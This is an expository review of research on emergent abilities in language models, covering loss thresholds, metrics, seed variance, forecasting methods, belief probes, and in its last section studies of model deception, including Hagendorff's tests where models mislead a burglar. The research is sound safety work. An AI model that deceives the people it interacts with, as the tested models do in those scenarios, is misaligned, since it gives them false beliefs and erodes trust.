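Most plots of emergent abilities have model size or training compute on the horizontal axis. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, instead uses pretraining loss, a model's average loss on its training text. A small model can reach the same loss as a large one if it trains on more text, so loss may be a better measure of how much a model has learned.

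"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports results for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. A checkpoint was tested about every 43 billion tokens on 12 datasets. On eight of these, including reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are multiple-choice exam questions in English and Chinese, and grade-school math problems in each language. On these four, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. (At a loss of 2.2, a model gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%, taking a geometric average.) Another 28 models, with at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, stayed close to guessing on all four.

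Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. A threshold in loss also implies a threshold in size. For a fixed amount of training data, loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model was, and N₀ and α are positive constants. If the ability appears when the loss falls below η, the smallest model that has it is the one with

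N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

More data lowers L∞, so a smaller model can reach the threshold. This would explain why false-belief performance in Pythia and Olmo 2 seemed to need both size and data. But the figure of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developers split it into tokens.

The flat stretch on the math problems could come from exact match, the only metric used for them. For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also tried two continuous metrics. One, the probability of the right option, stayed around 25% until the loss reached the threshold and then rose. This is good evidence, because a change in confidence alone can't move that average. The right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, so a model averages 25% whether it always gives A a probability of 100% or gives every letter 25%.

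The other metric, the Brier score (lower is better), started improving before the threshold. Du and colleagues argue that this wasn't real progress on the task, because the score also improves when a model that is guessing becomes less confident. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75, and their models didn't score below that until they passed the threshold. Du and colleagues make the same objection to Schaeffer and colleagues' rescoring of LaMDA, where they think only the largest model beat the guessing baseline, though they had to infer how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores. However, requiring a score below 0.75 is too strict as a test of knowledge. A model that is always fully confident and right 40% of the time does better than the 25% expected from guessing, but its Brier score is 1.2.

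Du and colleagues found that scores stayed flat until the loss fell to a threshold, then climbed gradually as it fell further. Berti and colleagues call this result a "jump", which is too strong. The result still fits the 2022 definition of emergence, because nobody could have predicted the climb by extending the flat part of the curve.

The flat part may also hide some change. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* grouped test questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, fell, and then improved steadily. The two trends canceled out at first, so overall performance stagnated. If something similar happened on MMLU, a continuous metric averaged over all questions would not show it.

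### Transliteration, translation and rare facts

The sharp change Wei found in the loss on a transliteration task is also a bend. The loss was already improving in smaller models, and only the rate of improvement changed suddenly. Wei thinks even that change in rate would have been hard to predict.

He also points to BIG-Bench metrics that give partial credit and still rise sharply at the same model size. Berti and colleagues cite Jacob Steinhardt's finding of a sudden improvement in French-to-English translation under BLEU, a metric that counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference version. But partial credit doesn't make a metric continuous. BLEU depends on the text the model writes, which changes only when a different word becomes the most probable one. The probabilities could be changing smoothly even when BLEU jumps, so the bend in the transliteration loss is better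 evidence.

Berti and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment in which Xinran Gu and colleagues mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text to study how models memorize rare facts. Until the biographies made up a certain share of the text, models memorized almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds showed up in the validation loss, which is measured on text held back from training. Stories about mistaken characters are also a small part of a model's training text, so this kind of threshold might apply to them, although memorizing a birthplace is very different from working out what someone believes.

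### Thousands of leaderboard models

The largest study to find no jumps is by Kun Sun and Rong Wang (2025), described here from Berti and colleagues' summary. Sun and Wang took scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. They fitted curves relating score to number of parameters and found no sharp transition on any of the 12 benchmarks. The curves rose and dipped in waves, and gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones. Sun and Wang call this pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

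MMLU was one of the benchmarks, and its scores bend clearly in Du and colleagues' models but not on the leaderboard. The metric can't explain this difference, because Du and colleagues also found the bend under accuracy, which is what the leaderboard mostly reports. If accuracy tends to create jumps, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue, the leaderboard should have many of them. Something about the data or the method probably smooths them out.

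One likely cause is the mixture of model families. Suppose four families each jump from 25% to 65% on a benchmark, at 1, 3, 10 and 30 billion parameters. Their average rises in even steps of 10 points, although every family improved abruptly. Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024) describe the smaller set of models, which covers 31 architectures, in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*. More than half of the models use the Llama architecture, and 63% are fine-tuned versions of other models. Only 13.5% are plain pretrained models, the kind in which researchers first reported emergent abilities. Many of the 1,186 points are therefore near-copies of one another, and 39% of the points fall between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

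Sun and colleagues also used a statistical method that favors smoothness. Generalized additive mixed models fit a smooth curve through the points, so a sudden step would appear as a steep slope at most. They adjusted for differences between architectures, but this kind of adjustment usually moves a model family's whole curve up or down without changing the model size at which the family starts to improve. The horizontal axis doesn't include the amount of training data.

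The leaderboard results are good evidence that parameter count alone poorly predicts when a model will acquire an ability, but weak evidence about whether any particular model or model family acquires it suddenly.

### Why an ability might arrive all at once

An ability can appear suddenly under every metric only if partial learning is nearly useless. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests how this happens. A language model contains many attention heads, which control how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. Some tasks are impossible unless certain heads draw on exactly the right tokens.

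One of their artificial tasks is an extreme case. The model receives 16 random binary digits and has to produce 16 more. Each new digit depends on three of the originals, and is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1, and 0 otherwise. Knowing two of the three still gives only a 50% chance of being right. A head that has found two of the three positions therefore doesn't reduce the loss, and no metric based on the model's answers could detect its progress.

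During training, the loss on each output digit stayed flat for a long time and then dropped abruptly. In the case that Baherwani and colleagues examined closely, the drop came just as two attention heads settled on the right positions in the text. When they repeated the training with a built-in bias toward those positions, the flat stretch disappeared. In a harder version with eight relevant digits, a model without the bias made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps, while one with it finished learning in under 1,000. The difficulty was therefore in finding the right positions, and it grew with the length of the text even when the rule stayed the same.

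In ordinary language, by contrast, partial knowledge usually helps a little. To see whether jumps also occur there, Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model reads a string of tokens, then reads the same string without its last token and has to predict the missing token. The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints, which were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Over the same interval, one attention head learned to attend to the previous token and another learned to find the token to copy, both of which the task requires.

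Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that solved the task and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. Changing only 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model evidently lacked only the patterns and already had the other parts it needed. They found the same on three other tasks, including one where the model has to work out that John gave a drink to Mary and not to himself. This partly meets the stricter definition of emergence, which requires evidence of a new mechanism. But they chose the 16 heads by how much each one helped on the same example they used to measure the recovery, which makes a good result more likely.

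Probability is also a problematic metric because it can look flat on a plot while rising quickly in relative terms. If it goes from 0.1% to 1%, 10% and then 50%, most of the rise seems to come at the end, but the log-odds (base 2) rise steadily from about −10 to −6.6, −3.2 and 0. Plotting log-odds for the Pythia models would show how much of the suddenness is real.

Studies that measure loss avoid this problem. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarizes work by Catherine Olsson and colleagues on induction heads, which let a model continue a repeated pattern. Olsson's team followed 34 models through training and measured how much the earlier text helped each one predict what came next. In every model with more than one layer, the benefit rose from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) to about 0.4 within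 a narrow window of training. It did not rise this way in one-layer models. This is probably the best example of a real jump in language models, though the ability is very basic.

### The same model with a different random seed

A model's random seed is the number that sets its starting parameters and, in many experiments, the order of its training data. Scaling plots usually show one model per size, so they can't show how much results depend on the seed. Baherwani and colleagues studied ten Pythia models of each size that differed only in their seeds. Some of the small models learned to complete the repeated string, and others never did. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

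In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size, using a different random seed for each. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of models scoring above 20% rose gradually.

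They checked whether exact match had created the two groups by rescoring the answers with a continuous metric, the loss on the worst-predicted digit of each answer. The groups remained. However, one change was sudden across all the seeds. No model succeeded with too few layers or attention heads, but some did very well as soon as there were enough. This minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

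Training only one model of each size can give misleading results, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a model gives the right one of two answers a probability of 95% if it has learned an ability and 50% if it hasn't, and that the share of seeds that learn the ability rises steadily with model size. The last two columns show what two researchers might see if each trained one model of every size.

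| Parameters | Seeds that learn the ability | Average probability over all seeds | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10% | 54.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 million | 30% | 63.5% | 50% | 95% |
| 100 million | 50% | 72.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 300 million | 70% | 81.5% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 billion | 90% | 90.5% | 95% | 95% |

The average rises by exactly 9 points at each step, although every model scores either 50% or 95%. Researcher A sees a clean jump between 100 and 300 million parameters and might conclude that the ability needs about 300 million. Researcher B sees the scores go up, down and up again. With these numbers, 57% of researchers would see a single clean jump, but they would disagree about where it was. The scores are probabilities, so researchers can make this mistake even with a continuous metric.

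Someone who saw only the averages would make the reverse mistake of concluding that the ability grows gradually in each model. The averages show how likely a model of a given size is to have the ability.

Averaging doesn't always produce a smooth curve, though. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model should move the main verb's "does" to the front, but all of its training examples also fit the simpler rule of moving whichever auxiliary verb comes first. Most of the 80 six-layer models learned the correct rule, but some consistently followed the wrong one. When the researchers raised the share of training sentences that favor the correct rule to 10%, the average over all 80 seeds jumped from near 0% to about 80%.

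They also tested MMLU, using a pretrained model with half a billion parameters. Training hundreds of these from scratch would have taken too much compute, so they reset only the last attention layer and the output layer, then continued training with 80 seeds. When 10% of the new training data was MMLU questions, the models again split into two groups, and the split remained under a continuous loss. But the lower group scored near 0%, well below guessing, because its models didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. So this jump was mainly in learning to answer with a letter, and it is weak evidence about the knowledge MMLU is supposed to test.

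The multiple-choice format might also explain the bend in Du and colleagues' MMLU results, but their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format. Du and colleagues think the bend appeared because MMLU was harder.

### What carries over to false beliefs

These results remove one argument against theory of mind arriving suddenly. Smoothly falling pretraining loss doesn't guarantee that every ability improves smoothly, even when researchers measure the ability well. Other jumps have disappeared under continuous metrics, but that isn't enough reason to dismiss a jump in log-odds, such as the late shift in Olmo 2 13B.

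The results on seeds also make the existing evidence on false beliefs harder to interpret. The comparison of Olmo 2 models used one model of each size, so the rise in average accuracy between 7 and 13 billion parameters might have been smaller or absent with different seeds. A smooth curve based on one model per size would be just as uncertain.

The question-forming experiment may be the closest parallel. A model trained on stories could learn to track what the character saw or simply to name the place where the object started, and both rules fit many stories about mistaken characters. If the random seed affects which rule a model learns, two models of the same size might do equally well on false-belief passages but very differently on true-belief ones. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that true-belief controls could also help show which rule a model has learned.

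It is much less clear that the attention mechanism carries over to false-belief tasks. Completing a repeated string takes a couple of attention patterns, whereas a false-belief passage requires a model to track an object, track who left the room and connect both to a question about one character. Performance could jump when the last of these parts develops if none of them helps without the others, but it would improve gradually if each part helps a little. Even on the simple string task, Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model learned different examples at different times, so they based their main analysis on single examples. An average over 192 varied passages would probably be smoother. They also call it an open question whether their findings apply to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

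Researchers can't use the ten-seed Pythia models to answer the question for false beliefs, because Rivière and colleagues found that even the 12-billion-parameter model stayed around chance. A proper test would need many seeds of a model with enough parameters and training data, which would be very expensive. Resetting the last layers of a pretrained model, as Zhao and colleagues did, would be cheaper, but it would mostly show how a model relearns to use what its other layers already contain. Either way, researchers would have to measure b and d separately for each seed. Otherwise, a split into two groups might only mean that some models are biased toward the starting place and others toward the final one.

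## Forecasting an ability before test scores show it

A continuous metric is useful for safety only if small models' scores on it predict what a larger model will do. Wei asked whether researchers could use the accuracy and loss of several small models on a task to predict a large model's loss, and then use that loss to predict when exact-match success will appear. He noted that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with about a thousandth of the compute, but that other behaviors were unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

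### Why the wrong answers matter too

Getting from loss to accuracy is harder than it sounds. The three authors of the 2023 "mirage" paper returned to the problem with several others. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a multiple-choice score. For a question with two options, it goes

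log p(right) → p(right) → p(right) / [p(right) + p(wrong)] → 1 if this share is above one half, otherwise 0.

The first arrow loses no information, since anyone can recover the log-probability from the probability. The second also depends on the probability of the wrong answer, so from that step on, a forecast of p(right) alone isn't enough.

Take the Maxi story again, with two imaginary models that also leave some probability for other words.

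| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cupboard" (right) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "drawer" (wrong) | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Log-probability of "cupboard" (base 2) | −3.32 | −2.32 |
| Share of "cupboard" among the two | 56% | 44% |
| Log-odds (base 2) | +0.32 | −0.32 |
| Brier score of the shares (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model is twice as likely to output "cupboard", but it now gets the question wrong. It has learned that the sentence will probably end with one of the two places in the story, which raises the probability of both. A model could easily learn this long before it learns anything about beliefs. The log-probability of the right answer would then rise smoothly for a reason unrelated to theory of mind.

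Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely a family's scores correlated with pretraining compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of the available options, that share fell to 40%. Switching to the Brier score didn't raise it, and switching to accuracy lowered it further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

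A metric can be continuous and still hard to predict, which is a problem for false-belief tests. The log-odds of the two places are a good measure of which place the model favors, but they are among the less predictable metrics because they depend on the wrong answer as much as on the right one.

These correlations with compute are for single questions, and they aren't forecasts. Averaging over many questions might give a steadier trend, but Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues doubt that it solves the problem, because moving probability from one wrong option to another affects accuracy differently depending on whether either is close to becoming more probable than the right one. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately for every question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together, but for a given probability of the right answer,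 the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

Predictable scores also seem to be the exception. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed the expected smooth relationship with pretraining loss on only 18. On the rest, scores jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. The setup also mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, went up and down as scale increased in one study but followed a smooth curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices, among other differences.

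*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on questions that take several steps. Their final scores stayed near zero before rising suddenly. A linear regression fitted to the 14 weaker models accurately predicted the performance of the five strongest on every intermediate step, but not on the last one. In part of the test the last step is a simple division, so errors from earlier steps had probably piled up, which fits the "mirage" account. But anyone relying on the regression would still have been wrong about when the models would start answering correctly.

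### Making the test easier for small models

If small models score zero, one remedy is to help them until they don't. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, did this by training models on the task itself. They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and described the score as flat until the pretraining loss L falls to some point E, and rising in a straight line after that:

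score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B.

Fine-tuning moved E toward weaker models, and more fine-tuning examples moved it further. The forecast comes from running this backward. Suppose that models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples start to improve at a loss of 2.1, those with 1,000 examples at 2.0, and those with 100 at 1.9. A model that sees only ten examples, in its prompt, should then start to improve at about 1.8. (The actual formula allows the trend to curve: E = k · (log D)^α + C, where D is the number of examples and k, α and C are fitted constants.)

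Using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, Snell and colleagues predicted the point of emergence to within 0.1 nats on all four of their benchmarks. They then withheld the later checkpoints to see how early they could have made the prediction. On MMLU and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the first models to show the ability had used about four times as much compute as the best model needed for the forecast. On CommonsenseQA and a grammar test, they had used only about twice as much. Snell and colleagues also forecast that Llama 2 would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at roughly 325 billion parameters, but they couldn't check because the largest Llama 2 available to them had 70 billion.

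A factor of four is useful but gives little warning when developers increase compute quickly. Two years later, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reached a factor of a thousand by giving models hints, without changing the models themselves. One kind of hint shows the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. A third mixes in the token predictions of a stronger model that has the solution in its prompt. With enough help, even small models get some problems right, and accuracy rises smoothly as the help increases.

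More help turned out to act much like more compute. In the simplest version of their formula,

accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃),

where C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, the β's are fitted constants and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If one unit of help is worth three factors of ten in compute, a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs and given that help should score what a 10²³-FLOP model scores alone. Researchers fit the formula to small models at every level of help and then set H to zero.

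In one series of open models, van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs to predict the GSM8K accuracy of a 10²³-FLOP model. Their prediction was within 3 percentage points of the true figure, 25.9%, while a standard scaling law was off by 13. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points, against 21 for the standard method. For math problems, this largely meets Wei's challenge, although the method changes the task and keeps the strict metric. But the main results leave out cases where every model in a family scored zero, so they don't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

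Other methods use information that already exists. Berti and colleagues describe two studies. Shengding Hu's team measured small success rates more finely, and another study used scores on simpler tasks as a proxy for later abilities. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the histories of many released models to predict how a new model's accuracy will develop. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves, but the average could be low even if the error was large on a task where accuracy jumps suddenly.

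Researchers could try both fine-tuning and hints on false-belief stories, but each has a problem. Fine-tuning on false-belief stories alone would probably teach a model to name the starting place, so the forecast would be about response bias. Snell and colleagues saw something similar when fine-tuning raised the scores even of models that hadn't yet begun to improve, probably because those models had learned which answers were common. The hint that most helped GPT-4 with transparent containers nearly stated what the character knew, and a model's ability to use such a hint might not improve at the same rate as its ability to infer beliefs.

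### Progress that the answers do not show

All these methods read a model's outputs. If an ability's parts are useless separately, any warning would have to come from inside the model.

The clearest demonstration uses parity, the same odd-or-even rule as in Baherwani and colleagues' digit task. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained small networks of many designs on this task. Loss and accuracy usually stayed flat for a long time and then changed abruptly, while the largest change in any single weight since the start of training grew gradually. This measure grew differently in networks trained on random answers, so it reflected more than the length of training.

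Each training step strengthened the networks' connections to the relevant digits slightly more than their other connections. The networks weren't just searching at random, because some random searches would have succeeded near the start, and none did in a million repetitions of one experiment.

One of their simplified networks makes it possible to calculate what this looks like. It sorts the inputs, each +1 or −1, into three groups with one relevant input per group, takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the three sums. All weights start at 1. If we ignore the noise in training, only the relevant weights change, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two:

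dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t),

with time scaled so that w would become infinite at t = 1. Suppose each group has 101 inputs. The 100 irrelevant ones add random noise of about 10 in either direction to each sum, which gives

accuracy ≈ ½ + ½ · [2Φ(w/10) − 1]³.

| Time (t) | Relevant weight (w) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 51.5% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 66% |
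| 0.95 | 20 | 93% |

Halfway through, the relevant weights have doubled, but a test would need about 250,000 questions to distinguish the network from one that guesses. Here the internal signal clearly comes before the change in behavior. But Barak and colleagues didn't use the signal to predict when the behavior would change, which would require knowing how high the signal has to rise first.

### A warning with a date

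Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to supply that missing part for induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. Induction depends on the previous-token attention head, which develops earlier and which Baherwani and colleagues also observed. Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers, differing only in random seed, on an artificial language. They acquired induction between training steps 5,650 and 7,400.

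When the earlier head formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. It gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of training. A rule based on training loss ranked the models just as well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected a change that had already begun.

Howe also predicted a range of steps for each model, and ranges 300 steps wide were right for all 15 models he had set aside for checking. He then fixed the rule before testing it on two new setups, where it was right for 10 of 10 models in one and 9 of 10 in the other. When he changed the learning rate or batch size, the number of steps of warning changed, but the head still formed about 84% of the way to induction. A rule based on that fraction was right for all five models in a further test.

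The false alarms are probably the most useful result for studying theory of mind. Howe trained some models that couldn't learn induction because their text contained no repetition or they had only one layer, and none of them set off the alarm. Then he designed a language in which looking at the previous token is useful for another reason. The head now formed in all 10 models that he had prevented from learning induction, setting off a false alarm in each. Requiring a slight improvement in behavior at the same time removed these false alarms and still gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. But the rule then depends partly on behavior, not only on what happens inside the model.

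This is strong evidence that such forecasts are possible, but the case was very favorable. The models were tiny, researchers already knew which head to look for, and Howe could train dozens of copies to learn how long the warning lasts. He found the same order of events in public models of up to about a billion parameters, but their checkpoints were too far apart to test the timing. One Olmo 2 model had the earlier head after 1 billion tokens and showed induction only at the next checkpoint tested, at 21 billion. Howe says that most abilities of concern have no known precursor, and that a leading developer has only one training run to look at.

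Tracking where objects are is an obvious candidate for a precursor to tracking false beliefs. In Olmo 2 13B's training, it generally came before correct answers about beliefs. But it also helps a model predict many kinds of text in which nobody is mistaken, so it could develop in models that never learn to track beliefs. This is the same situation as Howe's second language, and an alarm based on object tracking would probably go off far too often.

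### Reading a belief from a model's activations

A more specific sign would be a representation of what the character believes. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for one in Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Whether Noor sees this depends on the version of the story. The story ends with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk."

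They recorded the activations of each attention head at the end of the text and trained linear probes on them. A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict yes or no. One set of probes predicted whether the statement was true, and another whether Noor would think it was true. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy. A probe can't do this just by detecting whether Noor saw the swap, because the right answer also depends on which milk the statement names.

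Mistral itself answered only 33% of the false-belief questions correctly, so its activations contained information about the character's belief that its answers mostly didn't reflect. This is the closest result to an internal sign of theory of mind that precedes the behavior. But it comes from a model that had already finished training, so it doesn't show that the information appears earlier in training than correct answers do. Zhu and colleagues left that question for later work.

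Decoding a belief does not show that the model uses it, because a probe trained by researchers can pick out information that the model ignores. To test for an effect on behavior, Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction representing "true for the character but false in reality" while the model answered. This changed the answers a lot, while pushing in random directions changed almost nothing.

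| Model | False-belief accuracy | True-belief accuracy | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 66% | 85% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 47% | 73% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 74% | 63% | 38% |

The last column matters most. Of Mistral's 33-point gain on false beliefs, 27 points came from stories where it also got the true-belief version right, compared with only 1 point of DeepSeek's 27-point gain. The rest of DeepSeek's gain came from stories where it failed the true-belief version, as we'd expect if steering had mainly changed its default answer (compare the "think vector" in Olmo 2 7B). So the same method seems to have improved belief-tracking in Mistral and mostly shifted response bias in DeepSeek.

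The Mistral result shows that later parts of the model can respond to this information when someone amplifies it. It doesn't show that Mistral normally relies on it, and a false-belief score of 33% suggests that it mostly didn't. Directions found on one kind of question also improved answers to other kinds, such as predicting what Noor will do, although the gains were smaller. The probes are therefore less likely to have learned only the wording of a single question.

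*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extends these findings to a model that processes video, reporting that a probe can read a character's belief from many of the model's attention heads, from the middle layers onward. However, a follow-up described in *Agentic Large Language Models* found that representations of other people's beliefs change with irrelevant details of the prompt, while those of the real situation are fairly stable. If researchers tracked a belief representation during training, their measurements might therefore reflect the choice of prompt as well as the model's progress.

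### Damaging the parameters that matter

A better test of whether a model uses an internal part is to remove that part from a model that can do the task. If only the answers about beliefs get worse, the model was probably using that part to work out beliefs.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, tried a version of this with individual parameters. They estimated how much each parameter affects a model's loss on stories like Kosinski's, excluded those that also matter for ordinary text, and replaced the remaining sensitive ones with an average value. Changing about 0.001% of the parameters noticeably lowered scores in most of the models, while changing random parameters had no such effect. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy on false-belief stories fell from 66% to 32% for unexpected contents and from 48% to 20% for unexpected transfer. The average over all eight kinds of story,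 including the true-belief controls, fell from 62% to 49%.

Damaging these parameters also lowered most models' scores on MMLU and made them worse at copying a passage of text, so we can't conclude that the parameters are where a model stores its theory of mind. Wu and colleagues trace the damage to how these models encode word positions. A model that loses track of word order will do badly on any story in which the order of events matters. Jamba, which doesn't use this kind of position encoding, did slightly better after the same treatment.

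Some of the changes were also shifts in bias. After the damage, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B was more inclined to repeat the container's label, whatever the character saw. Its accuracy rose from 88% to 96% on the false-belief contents stories but fell from 41% to 17% on the versions where the character opens the container. Wu and colleagues reported the amount of damage that lowered each model's overall score most, so their figures probably exaggerate the typical effect.

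The experiment used only fully trained models, so it does not show whether the sensitive parameters change before false-belief scores do. Even if they did, the change might only reflect the model getting better at following text.

### What an early sign of theory of mind would need

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists predicting new abilities from a model's internals as an unsolved problem. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning mostly strengthens mechanisms a model already has. If that holds for false-belief tasks, researchers could check the results of probes and fine-tuning against each other. If a checkpoint starts passing these tasks after fine-tuning on only a few examples, a probe should be able to find a representation of the character's belief in the checkpoint before fine-tuning.

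The Olmo 2 checkpoints would be a good place to look for an early sign. Researchers could train probes for the character's belief at closely spaced checkpoints, using varied stories, and compare the probes' accuracy with b, the model's bias toward the starting place, and d, its sensitivity to what the character knows. A rise in probe accuracy well before the rise in d could be an early warning. To find out how often it gives false alarms, they would also need models that learn to follow objects and people but never learn to track beliefs. Those will be much harder to make than models that can't learn induction, because it isn't clear what to leave out of the training text.

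## How deception and persuasion change with model scale

An early sign of theory of mind would matter for safety mainly because deception and manipulation seem to draw on it. Researchers have also measured those abilities directly. Some studies score each answer as right or wrong, as most false-belief tests do, while others measure how much people change their minds after talking to a model. Attitude change is a matter of degree, so measuring it is a good way to test whether a social ability grows gradually.

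### What deception needs from theory of mind

Keller and Eisenmann trace the link between deception and theory of mind to Wimmer and Perner's 1983 study. If Maxi plans to keep his sister from finding the chocolate in the cupboard by telling her it is in the drawer, he has to understand that she can believe something false and will act on it.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines persuasion as influencing someone through their thinking, in a way that they could in principle resist. Manipulation is covert persuasion that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, and deception is manipulation that gives them false beliefs. Deception is strategic if a system does it selectively, when its instructions or incentives favor it.

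These definitions don't mention theory of mind, and Jones and Bergen list it as only one of more than ten things that could make a model persuasive. A model also has access to far more facts than any person and writes quickly and cheaply. Developers can reward it directly for changing people's minds, and it might then learn whatever persuades them without representing anyone's beliefs. Sending a scam email to a million people doesn't require modeling any particular recipient's mind either.

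Passing a false-belief task doesn't show that a model can manipulate people, since a model can predict what someone will do and still respond badly, as LLaMA-2 did at rock-paper-scissors. Ability and disposition also need separate tests, because a model that can deceive may not do so, just as most people can lie to a shop assistant but almost never do.

### Sending a burglar to the wrong room

*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, July 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2024) tested ten models on 1,920 short tasks. In half of them, the model has to say what someone falsely believes, and in the other half it has to choose an action. In one of the action tasks, the model is in a house with a burglar who asks which room contains an expensive item. The model doesn't want him to steal it, and it can point to the right room or to one with a cheap object. In another, it has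 to put a label on one of two boxes before a burglar arrives.

In the second-order versions, the burglar also knows that the model plans to trick him. The model should point to the correct room, because he will then go to the other one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the belief tasks and the percentage of successful deceptions on the action tasks.

| Task | ChatGPT, room | ChatGPT, label | GPT-4, room | GPT-4, label |
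|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order belief | 99% | 83% | 99% | 98% |
| First-order deception | 90% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Second-order belief | 86% | 94% | 95% | 99% |
| Second-order deception | 6% | 3% | 12% | 62% |
| Second-order deception, reasoning step by step | 3% | 4% | 70% | 73% |

Hagendorff concluded that the ability to deceive had emerged in the newest models and was "non-existent" in earlier ones. His claim about the earlier models is too strong. GPT-3-davinci-003 chose the deceptive action 62.7% of the time, which he counts as chance. But with at least 480 answers, that average is more than five standard errors above 50% if we treat the answers as independent. They aren't fully independent, since all the tasks are variants of eight templates, but the score could easily reflect a weak version of the ability.

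The templates could also make the change look sharper than it was, because scores on nearly interchangeable questions tend to jump, and Hagendorff recorded only the answers, not their probabilities. He was more careful in the body of the study, where he wrote that it is hard to set a threshold for having the ability.

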